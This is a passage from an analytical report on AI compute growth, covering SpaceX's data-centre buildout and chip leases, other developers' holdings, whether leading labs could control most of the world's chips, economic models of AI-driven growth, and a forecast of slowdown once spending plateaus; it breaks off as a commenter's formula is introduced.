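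Chips take time to install once they arrive. The cloud company CoreWeave used to need about three months, but by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. New chip models can take longer. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025. SpaceX plans to use only Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, so it could face similar delays. If it were adding 7 GW evenly over 2027, a three-month delay would push 1.75 GW into 2028.

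SpaceX's spending gives another way to estimate how much it will build. Its capital expenditure on AI was $0.5 billion in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025, according to Bavto (2026). *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that it was $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. SpaceX expects total capital expenditure, most of it for AI, to reach $35 to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that a gigawatt costs $30 to $50 billion.

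If SpaceX kept spending at the fourth-quarter rate throughout 2027, it would spend $140 to $160 billion, enough to add roughly 3 to 5 GW and reach between 5.5 and 8 GW by the end of the year. The lower half of this range looks more likely because SpaceX spent $32 billion on AI in the second and third quarters and added 0.7 GW, or $46 billion per gigawatt. Some of that money probably paid for chips that weren't yet running, so the true cost per gigawatt may be lower.

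Reaching 10 GW would probably require spending at about twice the fourth-quarter rate, and reaching 13 GW about three times that rate. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect Nvidia to help by letting SpaceX pay for some chips later. Planning for 6 to 8 GW seems more sensible than planning for 10 GW, though SpaceX has built faster than sceptics expected before.

### Who uses SpaceX's chips

SpaceX had announced four large leases by September. The terms below are from Heffernan, except for Anthropic's share of Colossus 2, which is from Epoch AI.

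| Tenant | Capacity | Price per month | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | All of Colossus 1 (over 220,000 chips) and part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion | To May 2029 |
| Google | About 110,000 chips | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Reflection AI, a start-up | GB300s at Colossus 2 | $150 million | July 2026 to 2029 |
| Unnamed | Undisclosed | About $1.11 billion | From December 2026 |

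The first three leases are worth about $81 billion if they run to the end. But Google's lease has the same 90-day cancellation clause as Anthropic's, and SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion of its cloud contracts as non-cancellable at the end of June, less than a fifth of the $81 billion. Some newer contracts are also short, including $6.7 billion of business that SpaceX signed in July for only six months.

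Tenants are paying a great deal for this capacity. Epoch AI presumes that Google's 110,000 chips are GB200s or GB300s. If so, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying around $4.50 per H100e-hour, about three times the going rate for long contracts in August 2025. That is about $45 billion a year per gigawatt, roughly what a gigawatt costs to build. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the premium to SpaceX's ability to deliver a large cluster in three to five months, which almost nobody else can do. They also calculate that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of GB300s by selling access to their models. That figure comes from a simulation and assumes that customers would buy everything the chips could produce, so it is better read as an upper estimate.

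These prices give SpaceX a strong reason to rent chips out instead of using them for Grok, its own model, but so far it has kept most of them. In mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, of which up to 1.1 million were available to SpaceXAI after the Anthropic lease. Musk's schedule would bring the total to 2.8 to 3.3 million by the end of the year. If Reflection AI and the unnamed tenant pay the same rate as Google, the four leases cover about 940,000 H100e, plus whatever Anthropic rents at Colossus 2. SpaceX would then keep roughly two-thirds of the total, or about three times what SpaceXAI had a year earlier.

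Forecasts of how SpaceX will divide its computing power in 2027 differ widely. Musk expects to use "maybe 10%" of it to train Grok and far more for inference and outside customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume that SpaceX will rent out half of what it adds in 2027 and use the rest to train Grok and the models of Cursor, the coding-tool company it bought. Heffernan cites a report that 60% of the first 10 GW is for internal use, but this includes SpaceX's engineering and Tesla as well as Grok. On these figures, SpaceX's own use could take anywhere from 1 to 6 GW of a 10 GW fleet.

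Much of SpaceX's growth may therefore show up as growth at other developers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues predict that Microsoft will become the largest tenant, perhaps with 3 GW, though this is not a signed deal. Under the 90-day clause, a gigawatt could also move from Anthropic to Grok, or to a higher bidder, within a few months.

### Google

Google has more chips than any other company, probably about 3.7 million H100e of its own TPUs and 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025 and slightly more than half would in 2026. She didn't make clear whether she was measuring power, money or computing speed.

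DeepMind's models use part of both halves. The Cloud half includes businesses' use of Gemini, Google's main AI model, alongside chips rented to outside customers such as Anthropic. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, alongside search, advertising, maps and translation. Epoch AI's median estimates are that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

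0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

DeepMind gets more than half of Google's compute only if it uses more compute within Cloud than Google uses for all its internal work outside DeepMind. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely. Anthropic, probably the leading seller of AI to businesses, had less than 1 million H100e for all its inference at the end of 2025. Google is probably third in that market, so it should have needed less than that for business use of Gemini, out of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e in the half of its compute that goes to Cloud.

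The 57% for the internal half is harder to defend. The main evidence is an expense that Alphabet, Google's parent company, calls "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI's whole research and development budget was $19 billion, of which it spent about $8 billion on the 900,000 H100e it used for research. Google's chips cost it less, perhaps under $1 per H100e-hour, because it designs most of them and pays no cloud company a profit. So DeepMind could have had as much research compute as OpenAI for less money, and about 1 million H100e is a reasonable guess. That would be more than half of the internal compute before counting any consumer use of Gemini.

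SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's compute, which implies a larger total. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because training happens outside Cloud and only 10% of Google's compute would be left for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and other internal work. Epoch AI's 90% range for DeepMind's share, 32% to 67%, is wide enough to allow for some error in either source.

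Google is short of compute despite owning so much of it. Its SpaceX lease adds only about 6% to the chips it owned at the end of 2025, at a price far above what its own TPUs cost, which a company with spare chips wouldn't pay. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect Google's capital expenditure in 2027 to be similar to the $300 to $500 billion they project for SpaceX.

### Meta

Of Meta's 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 1.84 million came from Nvidia and 460,000 from AMD. The total excludes a small number of chips Meta designed itself. Around 1.7 million H100e were in operation. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs used slightly over half of these and recommender systems used the rest.

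The evidence for that split is thin. Industry analysts guessed on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips, while SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the chips Meta added in 2025 to the lab. Meta said early that year that most of its capital expenditure would go to its "core business", but that includes ordinary servers and buildings as well as recommenders, so recommenders did not necessarily get more than the lab. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of capital expenditure goes to AI and 51% goes to the core business. Recommenders could then account for as little as 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending.

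Recommenders compete strongly with the lab for chips. They are large transformers, the same type of model that underlies chatbots, and Meta credits them with much of the growth in an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year. Giving them more chips raises revenue almost immediately. However, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and the company spent heavily on hiring researchers in 2025, so the lab's share has probably risen since.

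Meta also rents computing power. Its publicly reported 2025 deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius add up to $7 to $8 billion a year at full size, if the Oracle deal lasts six years. At 2025 prices, that would rent 600,000 to 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate is that only 91,000 H100e of this was running by the end of 2025, with a one-in-four chance that none was. CoreWeave's accounts suggest that in early 2026 Meta was using at most a third of what it had ordered from CoreWeave. If Meta gives the rented chips to its AI lab, as Epoch AI assumes, these deals alone could raise the lab's compute by more than half during 2026.

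Meta's own construction adds more. Its Hyperion site in Louisiana had 1,632 MW of IT power live by October 2026, out of a planned 5 GW. That would be enough to run 1.9 to 2.0 million H100e of GB200s or GB300s, nearly as many H100e as Meta owned at the end of 2025. It is still uncertain how many of them serve the lab, and Meta may start selling some of its capacity to other companies.

### Microsoft and Amazon

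Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, but neither has disclosed how much compute this takes. Most of their traceable capacity serves OpenAI and Anthropic. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count more than 10 GW of contracts that Microsoft signed in the first seven months of 2026, worth about $300 billion and mostly for late 2027 and 2028. They also estimate that OpenAI's $250 billion agreement with Microsoft covers about 7 GW. The best use of Microsoft's remaining capacity may be running OpenAI's models for its own customers, since Microsoft no longer has to share that revenue and pays none of the training costs. Microsoft's largest known project is Fairwater in Wisconsin, planned at about 2.3 GW of IT power by May 2028.

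Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, drawing about 1.2 GW. If Anthropic used 0.7 GW of that, which Epoch AI thinks is plausible, about 0.5 GW was left for Amazon's other customers and its own models. Amazon also has many Nvidia chips, so its researchers could use more than 0.5 GW.

### Chinese developers

Evidence on Chinese developers is older and much weaker. Epoch AI's estimates of chip users don't cover any of them, and the figures below come mostly from 2024 and 2025. These figures are more reliable as order-of-magnitude estimates than as a basis for ranking the developers.

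DeepSeek is the smallest of the three best-known developers. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model describes a training run on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterwards that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, many of them weaker models. That suggests between 10,000 and 50,000 H100e at the time. A lack of money probably isn't holding DeepSeek back. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mention a leaked investor call in which the company said its chips pay for themselves in ten months.

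ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is much larger. The research firm Omdia estimated that it ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Some were H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules and which perform 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The order therefore amounted to between 35,000 H100e, if almost all the chips were H20s, and 230,000, if almost none were. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, slightly more than SpaceX now spends on AI in a quarter, and much of it serves cloud customers. ByteDance and Alibaba each plausibly had between 100,000 and 600,000 H100e at the end of 2025, but this range is a guess based on purchases and budgets.

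American export controls are the main reason these fleets are small. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules to cover the H800. The H20 could be sold without a licence until April 2025, when the government restricted it too, but it relented that summer. A million H20s would add only 150,000 H100e. That is a fair measure of their value for training, but it understates their value for inference, because the H20 has fast memory.

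In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. An H200 counts as one H100e, so 100,000 of them would add as much computing power as about 670,000 H20s. China could import several times as much computing power without importing more chips. This would require Washington to grant the licences and Beijing, which has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, to allow the imports.

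Domestic chip production is the other limit on Chinese developers. An American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Private estimates went as high as about 800,000, partly because Huawei had stockpiled components made in Taiwan. If each chip has about three-quarters of an H100's peak speed, Huawei made between 150,000 and 600,000 H100e for the whole country, while OpenAI alone added about 1.4 million. Future output depends on how many advanced chips and how much fast memory Chinese factories can make.

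Chinese companies can get around both limits by renting chips abroad. US export rules restrict shipments of chips to China, but at least through 2025 they didn't generally stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre. ByteDance has done this on a large scale, so its compute could grow considerably faster than imports and Huawei's output would allow, as long as the US still permits such rentals.

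## The view that growth continues until a few companies use most of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together used at most about a quarter of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than world supply for some years by taking chips that would otherwise go to others. In August 2026, while interviewing Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that world capacity doubles each year while the leading labs triple theirs. A lab that had 2 GW at the start of 2026 and kept tripling would have 6 GW at the end of that year, 18 GW at the end of 2027 and 54 GW at the end of 2028.

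These figures are for each lab separately. The transcript, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), is ambiguous at first, but Dwarkesh Patel later speaks of "north of 50 gigawatts per lab" and 100 GW for the two. He extrapolated the figures himself rather than taking them from a SemiAnalysis forecast. Dylan Patel agreed that the two labs were on course to control most of the world's usable computing power, but he called 100 GW by 2028 "a very aggressive goal".

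### Testing the 54 gigawatts

Dylan Patel estimated how much capacity the world will add and how much of it the two labs will take. The last two columns below are calculated from his estimates and the tripling series.

| Year | World adds | Two labs' share of this | Two labs add, at that share | Two labs add if each triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 30 GW | about 30% | 9 GW | 8 GW |
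| 2027 | 50 GW | 40–50% | 20–25 GW | 24 GW |
| 2028 | about 70 GW | 70–80% | 49–56 GW | 72 GW |

The two calculations agree until the end of 2027. In 2028, tripling would require slightly more capacity than Dylan Patel expects the whole world to add, or 90% of the 80 GW he gave as an upper bound. The 70–80% in the table is the share he thought the labs would need to reach a combined 100 GW, but it would give them only 82 to 94 GW in total.

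The cost test gives a similar result. Dylan Patel estimates that the servers and networking for one gigawatt cost $40 to $50 billion. A lab that grew from 18 to 54 GW in 2028 would add 36 GW, which would cost $1.8 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. In the same interview, Patel forecast more than $2 trillion of AI capital spending worldwide in 2028, which would cover one such lab, but two would need $3.6 trillion.

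He later put the 2028 total at $3 to $4 trillion, with over $2.5 trillion of it for computing equipment and the rest for buildings and power. That range fits his other figures, because 70 GW of equipment would cost at least $2.8 trillion. But two labs tripling their computing power would still need more equipment than the world was buying.

Public contracts support much less growth than this. We estimated earlier from those contracts that the two labs will have about 19 GW at the end of 2027, or perhaps 23 GW if we include the compute that cloud companies use to serve the labs' models, as Dylan Patel does. Even 23 GW is only about two-thirds of the 36 GW that tripling implies. Patel says his 2027 share reflects deals the labs have already signed, and SemiAnalysis may well know of some that aren't public. However, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 also suggests less than 18 GW.

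A more defensible version of the projection puts the two labs at 80 to 90 GW by the end of 2028, about half of the world's capacity. The 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025 would draw about 23 GW if they were all H100s. Adding Dylan Patel's 150 GW brings the world's total to 173 GW. (He agreed to a total of more than 200 GW, but that would require the world to have started with about 50 GW.) The labs would have a larger share of computing power than of watts because more of their chips would be new. If each year's chips do a third more arithmetic per watt than the previous year's, half of the watts would provide about 57% of the computing power.

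### Why other users might give up their chips

The labs can take a growing share of the world's chips only if they outbid other users. Renting compute costs $10 to $15 million per megawatt a year, and Dylan Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. A cloud company or a weaker AI developer that earns less from its chips makes more money by renting them to Anthropic, as SpaceX has done.

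He thinks the labs would have to pay $25 to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the new supply in 2028. At current prices almost anyone can make money by running a free Chinese model on rented chips, so the labs would have to outbid many small buyers. He also doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would be willing to sell that much.

Rents that high are still unusual. Most builders have to find a customer before they can borrow, so they sign contracts early and at ordinary prices. SpaceX and Meta can finance a data centre first and auction its capacity once it works. Dylan Patel expects most compute to rent for under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. This helps the labs in the short run because they can lock in cheap capacity years ahead, but any other creditworthy company can do the same.

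His main doubt is whether regulators or safety concerns will keep the labs from releasing their best models. If they do, the labs' revenue per megawatt would fall towards everyone else's, and they would lose their advantage in bidding. He cited OpenAI's two-week training pause and the delayed release of its Astra model as early examples.

### The arithmetic of a rising share

In May 2026, Epoch AI published a simple calculation of how long this can go on. It follows from one formula:

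share after *t* years = share today × (labs' growth ÷ world's growth)^*t*

Suppose the two leading labs have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. Epoch AI calculates that it doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. (The exact results are 2.4 years and 84%.)

The answer depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates, as these calculations from the same formula show:

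| Labs' compute grows | World compute grows | Share doubles in | Share goes from 20% to 80% in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times a year | 3 times a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 times a year | 2 times a year | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 3 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

The third row uses Dwarkesh Patel's growth rates, which are in gigawatts, while the other rows are in H100e. Tripling in gigawatts is roughly the same as quadrupling in H100e, so he and Epoch AI differ mainly about the world total.

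Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, when 2.7 times as much was installed as in 2024, and expects the stock to roughly triple again in 2026. That forecast looks slightly high, because hyperscalers' spending is growing only fast enough for them to buy 2.2 to 2.5 times as much new compute each year, which would make the total stock grow 2.5 to 2.7 times. If the stock grew at that slower rate and the labs still quadrupled their compute each year, their share would pass 80% in about 2029 rather than 2031.

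The starting share is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Adding SpaceXAI raised the range to 20% to 30%, and with the labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was "probably" still under half. Epoch's later estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents, which is 38% of the world total if new chips take three months to install and 51% if they take six. If the labs' share then grew by a third each year, it would reach 80% in 1.6 to 2.6 years.

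The growth rates come from very little data, as Epoch AI acknowledges. They cover two years for OpenAI and only one for Anthropic.

The labs probably can't reach 80% on ordinary commercial terms. Recommender systems, smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and scientific and image-generation models use the rest of the chips. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's compute, and Dylan Patel estimates that China receives less than a tenth of new capacity. If Google, Meta and China kept all their compute, OpenAI and Anthropic could reach at most about 57%, which would take 3.6 years at Epoch AI's growth rates. They could exceed that share if other owners supply them, since Google already rents chips to Anthropic, and Meta may start selling capacity.

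The labs would also run out of new chips to buy well before they were using all the chips in the world. If a lab's stock of chips quadruples each year while the world's triples, the lab adds three times its existing stock and the world adds twice its own. The lab's share of new chips is therefore 1.5 times its share of existing chips, and it would need every new chip once it had two-thirds of the world's stock. Starting from a 20% share, that takes a little over four years. Dwarkesh Patel's series reaches this point sooner, in 2028, because Dylan Patel's figures have world capacity growing by only about 70% that year.

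### What fourfold growth would cost after that

Once the leading labs' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. With price-performance improving by 30% to 49% a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1 each year.

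Even at the lower rate, $1 trillion in 2027 becomes $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.3 trillion in 2029, $20 trillion in 2030 and $53 trillion in 2031. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of world output, so the 2030 figure would be nearly a fifth of everything the world now produces, and the 2031 figure about half. If the labs could still increase their share, these amounts would arrive a year or two later but follow the same pattern of growth.

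A different calculation in the interview gives a similar scale. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that building 100 GW a year would cost $5 trillion at current prices. Dylan Patel thought $7 to $10 trillion was more realistic, because companies must also pay for the buildings and power plants that later years will need. By his forecasts, the world will have around 270 GW at the end of 2029, so even spending this much would increase the total by only 37% in 2030.

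Epoch AI concludes that growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Some economists and AI researchers think it will.

### Whether AI could pay for more chips by raising output

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of how AI could finance its own expansion. Each year, the model's economy divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research into better chips and algorithms. Better algorithms get more out of each chip, so the model uses "effective compute", which is raw computation adjusted for software progress. More effective compute in training lets AI do a larger fraction of the economy's tasks. Compute not used for training runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. Their work raises output, and part of the increase buys more chips.

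In the technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), every tenfold increase in effective training compute above a starting threshold automates the same additional fraction of tasks, until AI can do all of them. If full automation takes 100,000 times as much compute as the starting threshold, for example, each tenfold increase automates another fifth of the tasks that people did at the start.

Economists who doubt that AI will cause very fast growth often point out that tasks depend on one another. A factory with unlimited free design work still needs people to assemble the product, so the tasks that AI can't do limit total output. GATE includes this effect, but it is weaker than one might expect. With the model's default setting, the standard formula for combining tasks implies that unlimited free labour in 30% of tasks raises the economy's effective labour supply about 2.5-fold, provided the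 displaced workers move to the other 70%. At 50% of tasks, the increase is nearly sixfold.

As a result, output in the model grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, compared with a recent world average of about 3% (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). In the same model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The figure is this high because workers earn around $50 trillion a year worldwide, and full automation would capture much of that value.

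Potlogea and Ho consider the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely", so they added three frictions: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, the model's economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. The first two cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still many times actual spending.

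That gap is the strongest reason to distrust GATE as a forecast of the buildout. In the model, a single planner makes all the investment decisions and, by default, knows in advance what AI will be able to do. Real companies have to persuade lenders, and they lose money if a competitor captures the gains. The model therefore estimates how much AI investment might be worthwhile for the whole world, which may be far more than companies can finance.

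GATE also leaves out several of the constraints that matter most here. It has no explicit limit on chip manufacturing or electricity, only a cost that rises more than proportionally as the chip stock expands faster. It assumes AI can replace people in physical tasks without needing robots. But it also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research outside computing, which would make growth faster.

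Mainstream estimates of the extra growth from AI are far lower than GATE's 30%. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists that figure next to 0.25% to 0.6% from an OECD study and 0.29% from a European Central Bank study. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts, applied to the US economy, comes to almost a quadrillion dollars by 2035. At the lower rates, the growth from AI would pay for almost none of its expansion. But some of the low estimates assume that AI will barely improve, so they don't really test the argument that better AI would raise growth.

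### Whether AI could build the chips and data centres itself

A second argument is that if AI can direct robots as well as people can direct their own hands, machines can build factories, power plants, chips and more robots without waiting for workers. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this an industrial explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes this case and notes that more chips and power would allow larger AI systems.

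They illustrate the pace with a toy example. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting the time to get permits. Suppose a set of automated factories could build an equal set in two years if all of them worked on it, but only three-quarters do and the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, so it doubles about every 2.5 years.

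Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates a faster rate from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each uses. He replaced human labour in the 2017 tables with robots and chips, then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it put all its output into making more of itself. At that rate, the economy would double about once a year. With construction delays included, doubling would take longer, but still well under two years.

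Today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because there would be no one to work in extra factories. People consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half of its output.

Even these growth rates wouldn't keep compute quadrupling every year. If AI's share of total output has reached its limit, spending on chips grows only as fast as the economy. The last column shows that growth multiplied by the same 30% to 49% improvement in price-performance.

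| Scenario | Output grows per year | New compute grows per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent world average | 3% | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| GATE with three frictions, 40% of tasks automated | 12% | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| GATE's default, 30% of tasks automated | 20% | 1.6 to 1.8 times |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's example | 32% | 1.7 to 2.0 times |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 52% | 2.0 to 2.3 times |
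| Binder, maximum rate | 100% | 2.6 to 3.0 times |

Computing power would grow fourfold a year in Binder's fastest economy only if price-performance also doubled every year. That is possible if AI greatly speeds up chip design, but none of these calculations shows that AI would do so.

Chip spending can outgrow the economy for a while because it starts as a small share of output. If it rose from 1% of world output to the 10% or 20% that GATE recommends, fourfold growth could last another two to three years. Spending a larger share of output on AI would therefore expand the buildout more in the next few years than faster economic growth would.

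Timing is a bigger problem for the industrial argument. Binder's rates apply to an economy that has already automated, and he expects the changeover to be slow at first. If AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived tomorrow, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. The labs could run out of room to increase their share of world compute in 2029 or soon after. For automated industry to keep growth going without a pause, such AI would probably have to arrive within the next year or so. Binder writes that current systems are "not close", and he treats 2030 and 2050 as equally open possibilities for its arrival.

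Forethought's *The industrial explosion* argues that in an earlier stage, which wouldn't need robots, AI could direct human workers well enough to raise physical output tenfold within a few years. A tenfold rise over five years would be 58% growth a year, enough for new compute to grow by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 each year. Chip-making may gain less than other industries, because its factories already use little manual labour and depend mostly on specialised machines. Forethought also expects physical growth to lag behind progress in AI software, partly because a robot takes longer to help build another robot than an AI system takes to help improve its successor.

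The supply of robots is the most concrete obstacle. In Binder's scenario, factories make tens of millions annually within a few years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that output across all types of robot has been doubling about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. Current suppliers of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, can make enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is about 30 times current humanoid production, but far below what Binder's scenario needs.

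Epoch AI expects that ceiling to rise, and the potential profits would be a strong reason to raise it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot working around the clock could do the work of five people earning $50,000 each and pay for itself in under six months. Binder assumes a cheaper robot and estimates six weeks. With returns like these, investors would fund new reducer factories almost immediately, but the factories would still take time to build.

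Binder has a good answer to the more general objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short. This answer works less well for shortages of specialised equipment, because freed workers can't quickly replace a missing machine. Binder models the changeover with only 71 broad sectors, so a shortage of a single component wouldn't appear in his results. Chip-making depends on several components that could run short, including the mirrors in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

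## The view that growth slows when spending stops rising

Larger budgets have added more to the growth of compute than better chips have, so growth should slow sharply once budgets stop rising. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) looked at training systems, meaning the chips that a company uses together to train its largest model. He concluded that their growth between 2022 and 2028 would take until about 2050 to repeat.

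This forecast applies only if AI has not become "a transformative commercial success" by about 2029. Revenue since 2025 has made that condition less certain. Nesov commented on the post that he didn't particularly expect the slow scenario but couldn't rule it out.

### Nesov's calculation

The speeds below are for 16-bit arithmetic, which runs half as fast as 8-bit on these chips. The last two rows extend the trend.

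| Year | Training system | Speed, FLOP/s | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10^18 | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | If the trend continues | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | If the trend continues | 1.9 × 10^23 | $770 billion |

Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. The 2026 system is OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

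Nesov puts the growth from 2022 to 2026 at 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. The rounded speeds in the table give 153-fold, with a range of 139 to 174-fold because the number of chips at Abilene is uncertain. All of these equal 3.4 to 3.6 times a year, so the rounding makes little difference.

He then splits the growth into spending and price-performance. The 2024 system cost about $45,000 per 10^15 FLOP/s. A Blackwell rack costs about $4 million and holds 72 chips of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, which is about $22,000 per 10^15 FLOP/s. Price-performance therefore doubled in two years, growing by a factor of 1.42 a year. Total cost rose from about $4.5 billion to $25 billion, a factor of 2.35 a year.

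Those two factors multiply to 3.3, not 3.55. The costs cover only 2024 to 2026, when training systems grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, compared with 3.7 in the previous two years. To get 3.55 from the same growth in spending, price-performance would have to improve by a factor of 1.5 a year. An earlier version of the argument, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, used almost exactly that rate. Spending also rose slightly faster in that version, so the 2028 system cost $150 billion and the 2030 system $900 billion.

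The dollar projections are much less precise than the growth rate. The extremes of Nesov's cost ranges put a 2028 system at $97 billion to $196 billion and a 2030 system at $430 billion to $1.4 trillion. He considers $140 billion borderline plausible but doesn't think anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI has become far more capable by then. His conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even $430 billion for one training system would be hard to finance on AI companies' 2025 revenue.

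If spending stops rising, computing power grows only through better price-performance, at about 1.4 times a year. Nesov calls this 3.7 times slower, meaning that any given increase takes 3.7 times as long. Growth of 3.55 times a year produces a 2,000-fold increase in six years. At 1.4 times a year, the same increase takes 22.6 years, from 2028 to 2050 or 2051.

One weakness is that these costs mostly leave out the buildings. Nesov later noted that the buildings, power supply and cooling at Abilene cost another $15 billion or so, for a total of $40 to $45 billion. If the 2024 system needed buildings at the same price per megawatt, the price-performance of a complete site improved by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3 a year. In that case, more of the recent growth came from spending, and growth would slow more sharply once spending stops rising, at least until companies can put new chips into old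 buildings.

### How fast price-performance improves

The date depends most on how fast price-performance improves, because that rate compounds over two decades. Nesov checked his figure of 1.42 times a year against an Epoch AI estimate of 1.39 after inflation. Epoch AI later estimated 1.49 times a year for 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66.

For that estimate, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chip models, with the best-selling models counting most. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

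With gains this uneven, a three-year trend depends a lot on how one fits it. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year, but a longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016, which is also about 49% a year over nine years.

The 49% figure covers only chips, not servers, networking or buildings. For whole training runs, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows compute growing by a factor of 5 a year and costs by a factor of 3.5. Compute per dollar therefore grows by a factor of 1.43 a year, very close to Nesov's figure. If chip development continues at its current pace, a factor of about 1.4 seems right for complete systems and 1.5 for chips.

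The next table shows how long another 2,000-fold increase would take at different rates with flat spending.

| Price-performance improves per year | Years needed | Starting in 2028, reached in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times | 42 | 2070 |
| 1.3 times | 29 | 2057 |
| 1.4 times | 23 | 2051 |
| 1.49 times | 19 | 2047 |
| 1.66 times | 15 | 2043 |

Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% alone moves the date by about ten years. But every rate in the table is far below 3.55, so the uncertainty is about how long the slow period would last, and it gives little reason to doubt that growth would slow.

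### The same forecast from the supply of chips

A commenter on Nesov's post, who writes as romeo, reached a milder slowdown by starting from chips instead of money. He is almost certainly Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. His formula is:

training compute = chip efficiency × chip output × share of chips used × training time

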